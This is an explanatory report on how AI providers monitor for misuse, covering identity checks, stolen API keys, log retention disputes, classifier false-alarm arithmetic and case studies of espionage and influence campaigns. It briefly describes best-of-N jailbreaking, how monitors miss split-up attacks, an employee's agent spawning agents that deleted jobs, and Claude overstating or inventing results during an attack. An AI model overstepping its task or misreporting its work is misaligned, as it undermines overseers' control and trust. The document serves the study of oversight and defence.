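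A threshold based on the amount of computing does not help either, because a short conversation about a pathogen uses too little to stand out. When the customer is an app company, even a perfect check on the company does not identify its users, so the model provider has to rely on the company to identify them.

Egan and Heim suggested light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones for the largest. For inference, it makes more sense to vary the checks by what the model will do for the customer. A person who wants help with an essay could sign up with an email address, while someone who wants a model to design viral proteins would go through vetting.

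### How attribution fails

Anyone who holds an API key can use it. Anthropic's investigators found suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it, using Anthropic customers' keys. One of them had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left there. Members of the group also took AI keys while breaking into companies.

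Attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an online identity platform, continue an attack on a nonprofit and work on a website that sold stolen payment cards. The key tied all this activity to its legitimate owner. Anthropic calls this "cover" and lists it as a benefit of stealing a key, along with free computing and the key's resale value.

A stricter identity check on the owner would not have prevented this, and could have made an investigation worse by giving the police a victim's verified name. Knowing the owner still helps, because the provider can contact them, and they can identify the requests they didn't make and cancel the key. That takes longer if the thief is careful. Another hacker in Anthropic's report used stolen keys for a month, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own.

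Reselling access to an account hides who is using it, even when the account isn't stolen. Anthropic traced one account, opened with a randomly generated email address, to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Even a perfect ID check would have identified only the reseller.

Some users do not know they are using the model. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers. Anthropic therefore received sensitive material from people who had never opened an account with it and thought they were using Kimi.

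Moonshot also used the answers for distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. Anthropic's investigations of distillation without permission provide unusually good figures on false accounts, although such distillation is not misuse in the sense used here. The last column of the table assumes that requests were spread evenly.

| Company | False accounts | Requests | Period in 2026 | Requests per account per day |
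|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Busiest day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

An account that sends six requests a day looks like a casual user, so a provider that demanded ID only from heavy users would have missed most of Moonshot's network. Anthropic instead looks for metadata that connects accounts, and tries to trace the whole network to one organisation. Banning accounts alone achieved little against Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second pool after Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts in one pool. These figures cover only the networks that Anthropic found.

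Requiring ID from everyone would make such networks more expensive, but criminals can get around that too. One group described in Anthropic's report sent victims to a fake website that relayed a real service's identity check. When a victim passed the check, the group captured the verified session and the victim's documents.

If criminals could buy a verified identity for $20 (another invented number), a network the size of Moonshot's would cost about $108,000. That might deter a small reseller, though probably not a large company. A lone fraudster needs only one account, so $20 would hardly deter them.

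### What identity checks cost everyone else

Identity checks can shut out legitimate customers who have no passport or driving licence, or whose documents don't match their current name. If a provider checked ten million people and wrongly rejected 1%, it would shut out 100,000. Some of them would turn to resellers, which would make misusers harder to pick out among the resellers' customers.

People also have good reasons to ask questions anonymously, for example about leaving a violent partner or reporting an employer's crimes. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues that KYC for cloud companies is not surveillance, because it would not give the government access to the content of customers' work. That argument is fair for companies that rent out chips, which normally cannot read the content either. It is much weaker for a model provider, which can read the conversations and would have a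 verified name to attach to each one.

The provider, or a firm it hires, would also have to store proof of identity, at least briefly. Such a store would attract thieves like the ShinyHunters affiliates who took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. Thieves can use data like this to open more false accounts, so a leak at one provider would weaken the checks at others.

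Requiring ID from every user would place a large burden on innocent people and still not stop misuse through stolen keys or resold access. The case for checks is much stronger for the largest compute customers, accounts that show signs of resale, and people who want capabilities that could help with a biological weapon. These groups are smaller, and many people in them already have an employer or institution that can vouch for them.

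However, vetting must continue after a customer gets access, because a thief who stole a trusted customer's key would get the access that vetting is supposed to prevent. A Russian-speaking criminal tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about thirty AI companies in four days.

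## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

When a company learns that someone has stolen its API key, it wants to know what the thief did with it. The model provider can answer only if it logged the requests and still has the logs. Nobody knows which key a thief will take, so a provider that wants to be sure it can answer must store every customer's conversations.

### How much to write down

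The lightest logging keeps only metadata, which would show when the thief was active but not what the requests were for. A provider can make the metadata more useful by running a classifier on each request and keeping the result when it discards the text. Anthropic keeps such results even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), to enforce its usage policy. These records can still be sensitive, because a label such as "self-harm" next to someone's account reveals a lot about them even without their words.

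A provider can also keep the text of only those requests that a classifier flags. If the classifier flags one request in 1,000, the provider stores about 0.1% of the text, and its staff can check whether each flag was right. However, the record omits anything the classifier misses. A thief might ask forty harmless-looking questions about a retailer's network before one raises a flag, and the provider would keep only the flagged one.

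The fullest grade keeps all content for a fixed period. Staff can then read the forty earlier questions, or search old traffic for an attack method that was unknown when the requests arrived. The drawback is that the company also holds innocent people's conversations, and a court may prevent it from deleting them on time. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how a court in the *New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had already erased. OpenAI said that customers with ZDR were unaffected because it never had their data.

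### What providers keep by default

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may include prompts, responses and classifier results, but approved customers can have their content left out of them. The 30-day default applies only to these logs, so conversations and files that a customer chooses to store on OpenAI's servers can stay there until the customer deletes them.

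OpenAI can also switch a ZDR customer to Safety Retention, under which OpenAI keeps only flagged content. It may do this for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Staff may then read the text that classifiers flag. OpenAI must warn the customer in writing before the switch, which would alert a customer who was committing the crime. The arrangement makes more sense when the suspects are the customer's users or people who have stolen its API key.

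How long Anthropic keeps data depends on the model. Its *Covered Models* lists six models that the company considers capable enough to need extra safeguards: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and of Claude Mythos, which is available only to approved partners. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to the DeepLearning.AI article.

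Anthropic's documents are hard to reconcile on its other models. *API and data retention* says that conversation content is not retained by default, but it also calls 30-day retention "standard". When Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for its strongest models in June 2026, it told business customers without ZDR that nothing would change for them. Business customers should probably assume that Anthropic keeps their text unless their contract rules this out.

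As on AWS's Bedrock, the text stays with the cloud company when customers reach Claude through a service that Google manages.

ZDR is mainly for businesses. OpenAI doesn't offer it on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic already kept conversations on its consumer plans before the June rule. Some employers also want long records. Anthropic's compliance tools store transcripts of certain sessions on employees' computers for six years by default.

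### Why a provider might need many requests at once

The main argument for keeping everything for a time is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. If each variation had a 0.5% chance of working (an invented figure), an attacker who sent 500 would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Although each prompt looks like an odd question on its own, 500 near-copies from one account are easy to recognise.

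Hacking can be similarly spread across agents and sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Each agent's requests might look like routine technical work.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why reading requests together helps. Suppose a classifier gives each request a suspicion score. Innocent requests average zero, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. An attacker's requests have the same spread but average 0.3. One request is almost useless as evidence, because scores vary by much more than 0.3 anyway. If the provider adds up *n* independent scores, the attacker's total is higher by 0.3*n* on average, but the standard deviation of the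 total is only √*n*. Measured in standard deviations, the attacker's total has therefore shifted by

shift = 0.3*n* ÷ √*n* = 0.3√*n*

For 100 requests, the shift is 3.0. If the attacker sends one request a day for 100 days and the provider deletes text after 30 days, the provider can add up only 30 scores at a time, which reduces the shift to about 1.6. If the attacker splits the 100 requests over ten accounts that the provider can't link, the shift for each account is about 0.95.

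The last column below assumes that the provider sets its threshold so that it wrongly flags one innocent case in 1,000.

| What the provider reads together | Requests | Shift | Chance of flagging the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single request | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| One account for the full 100 days | 100 | 3.0 | 46% |
| One account through a 30-day window | 30 | 1.6 | 7% |
| One of ten unlinked accounts | 10 | 0.95 | 1.6% |

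The 30-day figure is for a single check. In 100 days the provider can make about three separate checks, which raises the chance of catching the attacker at least once to about 20% but roughly triples the number of innocent accounts it flags. A single check with a 90-day window would have a 40% chance of catching the attacker.

How long logs need to be kept depends on how slowly the attacker works. Someone who tries 500 versions of a prompt in an afternoon would stand out in a one-day log. A 30-day log would cover the three weeks for which attackers used one stolen Claude key, but not all the activity of a spy who works slowly for half a year. If someone uses ten accounts, linking the accounts through a shared payment card may help more than keeping the logged text for longer.

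Logs also help people investigate attacks that the provider missed. If a retailer discovers a break-in 45 days after it happened, a provider that deletes logs after 30 days will no longer have the attacker's requests, unless a classifier flagged them at the time.

### What the independence assumption hides

The calculation counts every request as independent evidence, but requests from one account tend to be similar. A security company's requests, for example, may all score high for the same innocent reason, so counting more of them does little to show whether the customer is honest.

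Suppose the scores of any two requests from the same account have a correlation of 0.1, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they move in lockstep. The shift becomes

shift = 0.3√*n* ÷ √(1 + 0.1(*n* − 1))

This gives 0.83 for 30 requests and 0.91 for 100, and it cannot exceed 0.95 however many requests the provider reads. Even this mild correlation removes most of the benefit of a longer window. A provider that knows which customers are security companies could recover some of that benefit by comparing them only with each other.

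Attackers can also hide harmful requests among ordinary ones. If the 100 harmful requests are mixed with 900 harmless ones from the same account, the shift falls from 3.0 to 0.95, even if the scores are independent.

On the other hand, adding up scores can understate what a log reveals, because two requests may mean more together than separately. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or which security tools can detect it. A defender might ask both questions too, but a monitor that can connect them can at least flag them for a closer look.

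### Keeping the scores but not the text

If adding up scores were enough, the provider could keep only a running total for each account, which takes a few bytes, and delete the text of every request immediately. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something. But Gogia also points out that security teams have worked with derived indicators as well as raw content for a generation.

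The best reason to keep text is that classifiers fail, and a stored score can't be more accurate than the classifier that produced it. For example, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the report, says that from May 2025 to April 2026, outside contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The setting that turned off these classifiers also turned off the record of classifier flags. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models during that time.

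Anthropic ran a new check on eleven months of stored transcripts. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the check flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. Running totals would have been useless because there were no flags to count before this check. A 30-day log would have covered only the last month.

Stored text can also help to clear people. In another incident in the same summary, an Anthropic employee's AI agent started other agents, one of which deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because nobody had logged the session. Similarly, if a classifier wrongly flagged a customer's account and only the score was kept, it would be hard to confirm that the customer had done nothing wrong.

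These examples support keeping text somewhere for a while, though not necessarily with the model provider. They don't show that 30 days is the right length, because that is too short for a failure that lasts eleven months and longer than necessary for an attack that lasts an afternoon.

### What storage costs

Storage is cheap enough that it hardly affects the decision. A token averages about four characters of English, or four bytes, so a log of 10¹⁵ tokens would take up about 4,000 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing it would cost about $80,000 a month.

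The base price of Claude Fable 5.1 is $10 per million input tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At that price, customers would pay $10 billion to send 10¹⁵ tokens. If the provider handled that many tokens every month, extending the retention window from 30 to 90 days would add $160,000 to its $80,000 monthly storage bill. Images, backups and a searchable index would cost more, but even ten times the original bill would be $800,000 a month.

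Examining the text is much more expensive than storing it. Reading the whole log once with a monitoring model priced at ten cents per million tokens would cost $100 million. A company may therefore keep far more text than it examines. The larger drawbacks of keeping text are that a leak could do damage and that some customers refuse to accept the log. Anthropic found out in 2026 how many customers would object.

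### Anthropic's 30-day rule and the customers who refused it

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and required 30-day data retention for both on every platform. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, especially for hacking and biology. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. A customer with such an agreement could turn on retention for one workspace and keep the old terms elsewhere, or stay with older models.

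Anthropic argued that it could not detect espionage or extortion campaigns if it discarded each request before seeing the next. It promised that staff could not read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open it in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, with each access recorded in a log they could not alter.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have held a copy of the questions. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them.

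Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains some of the difficulty. A bank that lets a new vendor hold its data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Some of the text may be legally privileged or contain non-public information about companies, and strict rules govern who may see it. Such a firm may need more than a promise that reviewers will rarely look at its data.

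In mid-August, Anthropic defended the rule in its risk report. It expected the requirement to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow", but considered it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic also argued that retention protects its customers. According to ai.rud.is, it had seen criminals use stolen accounts and keys to attack the companies that owned them, and had caught several only by looking across many requests.

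### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's retreat

OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19 it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering ZDR to eligible API customers. Without naming Anthropic, it noted that some recent models came with a requirement to let the provider keep sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' obligations.

OpenAI agreed with Anthropic, however, that some serious risks show only across several interactions. Its existing checks for ZDR customers covered each interaction separately, so it previewed Private Safety Processing. In this system, software looks for patterns in text that the customer stores or holds the keys to, and reports only the kind of risk it found to OpenAI.

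A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required text in their own cloud storage (Popular AI, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*). Anthropic announced the plan on September 1 under the name Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

The temporary exemption was a larger concession than EFS. EFS still stores text so that Anthropic's software can compare requests over time. Under the exemption, Anthropic kept running its real-time classifiers but gave up the stored text, which it had called essential a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's own argument about stolen keys still applied to the exempt customers, even if they were established businesses and unlikely to be criminals, because a thief would want a large bank's key.

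OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing on September 22, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. EFS entered public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

### The rules in December 2026

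Anthropic's June rule still applies to every organisation that has a ZDR agreement and has not received notice that it is eligible for an exemption. The table shows what happens to the text of a request to Fable.

| Customer | Where the text goes |
|---|---|
| Person on a consumer plan | Anthropic keeps it under its consumer terms |
| Business without ZDR | Anthropic or the cloud host keeps it for at least 30 days |
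| Business with ZDR but no notice of eligibility | The same, or the business can't use Fable |
| Business with the temporary exemption | Nobody keeps it after the request, with exceptions for flagged content and legal duties |
| Business using EFS | The customer keeps it in its own cloud storage |

The temporary exemption is for a company's own internal applications, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. Pogorelec reports that EFS support for Microsoft's platform is still to come.

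"Zero data retention" can now mean two different things. Under the older arrangement, nobody keeps the text for safety monitoring. Under EFS or Private Safety Processing, the customer holds a copy that the provider's software can scan. Either may satisfy a customer worried about the provider's staff, but a customer worried that thieves or a court might obtain the text has to ask whether a copy exists.

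### How far competition explains the retreat

Customer complaints may have been enough to bring about Anthropic's exemption even without OpenAI's offer, so the episode doesn't establish that no company can log more than its rivals do. Anthropic had developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a group that represents the largest US banks, and it can hardly have done all of that in the thirteen days between OpenAI's offer and its own announcement. However, Anthropic had warned about competitors before announcing the exemption, and the complaints carried more weight once customers had somewhere else to go.

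It is unclear from sales figures how much business Anthropic lost because of the rule. Willison (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that issues business payment cards, showing that Fable 5 received 8.0% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models in July, compared with 28.0% for the older Opus 4.8. Willison attributes the low share to Fable's price. With the September release, Anthropic relaxed the rule and also cut by 75% the price of rereading text that Claude had already processed, which makes the rule's effect on sales even harder to isolate.

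The dispute is better evidence of which customers can change a logging policy. Large businesses had lawyers, contracts and a rival supplier they could switch to, and they obtained an exemption and then control of their own logs, while people on consumer plans got neither. If competition keeps working this way, the companies best able to protect their own data will also get the strongest privacy terms.

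Monitoring continued despite competition. OpenAI moved from checking single interactions toward checking patterns across them, and Anthropic kept its plan to do the same but moved the text describing it. Gogia says the remaining disagreement is over who holds the evidence. A law that bound every provider would remove the penalty for being first, but it would still have to specify whether a log held by the customer counts.

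The episode also does not show how much misuse the 30-day rule catches. Anthropic's September threat report describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which criminals used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, the only models to which the rule applied. It credits the safeguards on those models, but the high price may also have kept criminals away, or Anthropic may have missed their activity. Better evidence would be a count of the cases that Anthropic detected only by connecting requests made days or weeks apart.

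## Finding misuse in the records

Keeping a log is easier than finding the few requests in it that involve misuse. Providers search in stages. A fast program checks everything, slower programs re-examine what it flags and compare activity across conversations and accounts, and people read the small amount that remains.

### Classifiers on live traffic

The earliest check happens while the customer waits. A classifier scores the prompt, the output or both, and if the score is above a threshold, the provider can refuse to answer or record a flag for later. Only a live check can keep the answer from the customer, but it has to be fast and use little computing power. If it scores each exchange separately, it will miss a harmful project made up of harmless-looking steps. Each wrong refusal also interrupts someone's legitimate work.

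Automatic checks are most reliable when the harmful material looks the same every time. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from software that matched a file to a hash, a digital fingerprint of a known image, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images. Hash matches are rarely wrong because the list of hashes covers only images that someone has already identified. No such list could exist for requests to test a network's security, because the network's owner may well have made them.

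A blocked request can also give investigators a lead. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The classifier had stopped every exchange about the application, but Anthropic looked further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, through a service with zero data retention. Without the block, Anthropic would have had little reason to investigate, because it couldn't see the content under the retention terms.

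### Why rare misuse produces so many false alarms

Suppose people have a billion conversations with AI models every day, and 100 of them involve serious misuse. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A classifier catches 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones:

true flags = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false flags = 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

About one flag in 10,000 is correct. The classifier wrongly flags only one in 1,000 innocent conversations, but innocent conversations outnumber harmful ones by ten million to one. Better detection would hardly help, because catching all 100 harmful conversations would add only one more true flag, and the million false ones would remain.

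For one flag in ten to be true, the 99 true flags could come with at most 891 false ones. The classifier would then have to wrongly flag no more than

891 ÷ 999,999,900 ≈ 9 in 10 million

innocent conversations, which is about 1,100 times better than 0.1%. A provider can get closer to this by raising the threshold for a flag, but it will then miss more of the misuse.

The result depends heavily on how common the misuse is. If 10,000 of the billion conversations were harmful, about one in 100 of the original classifier's flags would be correct. Monitoring is therefore easier for common crimes such as fraud than for attempts to build a biological weapon, where a missed case could do the most harm.

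### How more stages help

The provider can pass every flagged conversation to a slower, more capable model. Suppose this model keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, and a further check of the rest of the account's activity does equally well. The figures in the last column are based on a person spending ten minutes on each flag and working eight hours a day.

| After this stage | True flags per day | False flags per day | Reviewers needed |
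|---|---|---|---|
| Live classifier | 99 | 1,000,000 | About 21,000 |
| More capable model | 89 | 10,000 | About 210 |
| Check of the whole account | 80 | 100 | About 4 |

Together, the three stages wrongly flag one innocent conversation in 10 million, a far lower rate than that of any single classifier in the example. But they miss 20 of the 100 harmful conversations, compared with one for the live classifier alone.

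The table is optimistic because it assumes that the next stage can dismiss a false flag as easily as any other innocent conversation. But both models may flag a virologist's question for the same reason. If the second model kept 20% of the false flags, 200,000 would remain and the provider would need about 4,200 reviewers. A later stage helps most when it uses different information, such as who the customer is.

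A provider can also search a smaller group in which misuse is more common. Suppose 50 of the 100 harmful conversations are among one million conversations on accounts that show signs of resale. The live classifier would produce about 50 true flags and 1,000 false ones in this group, so about one in 21 flags would be right without any improvement to the classifier. Anthropic did something similar when it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for both good and harm.

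A search limited to one group of customers misses misuse by anyone outside it. It also puts innocent members of the group under suspicion more often than other customers, which is harder to justify when the group is selected by country or profession than by false payment details.

### What screening costs

Storage, as calculated earlier, is almost free. Suppose a provider handles 10¹⁵ tokens a month and runs all of them through a classifier that costs $0.05 per million tokens:

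10¹⁵ ÷ 10⁶ × $0.05 = $50 million a month

That is 0.5% of the $10 billion that customers would pay for this traffic at Claude Fable 5.1's input price. A company that sells a small model for 50 cents per million tokens would have to spend 10% of its revenue on the same classifier. Sellers of cheap models therefore have a stronger reason to screen less or use a weaker classifier.

The stages save money as well as reviewers' time. If the second stage used a model that costs $10 per million tokens, checking all the traffic would cost $10 billion, as much as the customers pay. Checking only the 0.1% that the live classifier flags would cost $10 million. The 210 reviewers, at an assumed $100,000 a year each, would add less than $2 million a month, so most of the bill would come from the cheap program that checks all the traffic.

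### Comparing conversations and accounts

Even the best classifier can't detect some kinds of misuse from a single conversation, because each conversation looks innocent. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that advertised their members as human. In two weeks in April 2026, these personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. To detect the misuse, someone had to notice that thousands of personas belonged to one business and find out what it told its users.

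In another case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic describes the requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches as individually mundane, but the manager's briefings to a director explicitly described the work as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer who reads a request for a price quote alongside one of those briefings can recognise it as part of that effort.

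This kind of analysis needs stored text, or at least stored scores that can be added up to reveal a weak pattern, and it usually comes late. For example, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group spread its work over many sessions, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

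### Grouping similar activity

Comparing every conversation with every other would take too much computation, so providers need a way to group them. One common method is to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then look for dense clusters. Anthropic's Clio, for example, groups conversations in a way meant to protect users' privacy. Providers can also use metadata to link conversations, such as a shared payment card or login address.

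Groups can be large. OpenAI connected more than 15,000 accounts to one campaign to copy its model, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Groups can also include things outside the provider's service, such as websites. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency. The agency had registered the sites' domains within ten weeks, hosted them on shared infrastructure, and required the same fixed output format in all its prompts. By the time Anthropic removed the account, the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, though few real readers seem to have responded.

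Once an analyst has confirmed one member of a group, there is reason to examine the others, and identifying them takes almost no extra work. But one wrong link can implicate many people at once. Customers of the same VPN, a service that hides a user's location, may share an internet address and nothing else. Even a correct link doesn't establish that an account was used for harm. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small team in Russia that was building software for armed drones, but eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

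### Investigation by people

Investigators work out what the activity was for, who was behind it and whether the harm was real. They can check a transcript against company registers, news reports and information from other providers, which a classifier on live traffic normally doesn't have access to. They may also learn of a case from a tip before any software flags it. Anthropic began investigating an account that wrote pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group.

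People investigate slowly, so a provider can give them only a few cases. Anthropic took ten days to map its best-known case, even with Claude helping to analyse the data.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude, so each task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity went on so long and so steadily.

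The records let Anthropic reconstruct how people and AI had shared the work. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of it, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Much of the evidence was metadata. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person. Claude also received far more text than it wrote, which suggests that it was sorting stolen data rather than explaining things to a reader. A legitimate company's agents could produce the same pattern, so metadata like this is more useful for supporting an existing suspicion than as a first sign of misuse.

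The group had already done damage by the time it was detected. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and in at least one of them Claude had searched databases and sorted the results by intelligence value. There were signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams.

Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it couldn't follow those teams. Its report omits the victims' names, the campaign's start date, and technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other organisations could have looked for in their own systems.

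The transcripts were also unreliable because Claude often overstated its success and sometimes invented results, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Both the attackers and the investigators had to check everything it reported. A logged claim by a model that it stole data is good evidence that someone attempted a theft, but investigators need the victim's own records to establish that it happened.

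### A Russian campaign in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers an espionage group that the company calls GTG-20006. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers associated with the Russian state. The group mainly targeted Ukrainian and European governments, embassies, defence companies and makers of military drones.

This group used AI at every stage, which made the logs unusually revealing. They showed target lists, fake login pages, malware and the handling of hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also showed AI agents watching for signs that a security product had recognised the group's malware, then rewriting it until the product no longer did.

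The operation had gone much further than a few break-ins:

- The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system.
- It broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used them to reach people connected with Ukraine.
- From a North African government authority, it took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies.

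Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, but it doesn't explain what first exposed the group or how long the group had used Claude by then, which are the details an outsider would most need to judge the monitoring. More reviewers might have shortened the delay if a classifier flagged the group in the first week and the investigation was slow, but they would not have helped if the classifiers failed and the first clue was a tip from a victim. Microsoft published a report on the hotel method in July, so other companies were investigating parts of the same campaign.

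### OpenAI's and Google's latest reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a sham research organisation in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). But much of what the organisation published seems to have been original work by local employees, who didn't know who they were working for.

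Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and these reports exposed them. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators create campaign material, so a search for propaganda would have found little. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which people running fake social media accounts asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that discussed how to stay hidden.

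Both operations were well advanced when OpenAI banned the accounts. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 for its reach, on a scale that ends at 6, and had never before disrupted an operation at that level. The Iranian operation had placed almost 100 articles under false names. However, some of the evidence about impact comes from the operators' own reports to a superior, which they had a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI did not know who the superior was and could not see all the campaign material, most of which the operators produced elsewhere.

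Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November by its threat intelligence group, draws on wider evidence, covering misuse of both Gemini and other companies' AI tools. Gemini's logs don't record what people do with other companies' models, so part of this evidence has to come from elsewhere. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) describes the main finding as a shift toward autonomous attacks. Two months earlier, Google had already found criminals and state-backed groups using AI to automate and enlarge their attacks, as Townsend reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). Other providers can use this trend to decide what to look for, but it is based on attacks Google detected, so it can't show how many Google missed.

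Even a provider that monitored its own service perfectly would see only part of most operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers seldom use just one platform and may use different AI models at different steps.

### How often flags are wrong

An outsider would need to know how much misuse a classifier catches and how many innocent conversations it flags, both measured on real traffic, to judge it. Providers publish little of this. The closest substitute is a count of successful appeals. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans.

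These figures allow very different estimates of how many bans were mistakes. The reversals are 0.12% of all bans, which would be the error rate if every wrongly banned customer appealed and won. They are also 3.3% of appeals, so if the customers who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned, about 47,000 bans would have been mistakes. Neither assumption is likely to be right. Many people would rather open a new account than appeal, and those who know they broke the rules may not bother. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself.

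Bans are the wrong unit for measuring a classifier's errors. Anthropic bans accounts for several reasons, including use from a country it doesn't serve, and a classifier can wrongly flag a conversation without anyone banning the account. Appeals provide no information about missed misuse, because only users who have been banned file them.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The gap Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 was a simpler failure. Its contractors had about 133 million exchanges with its models without biological classifiers or records of flags.

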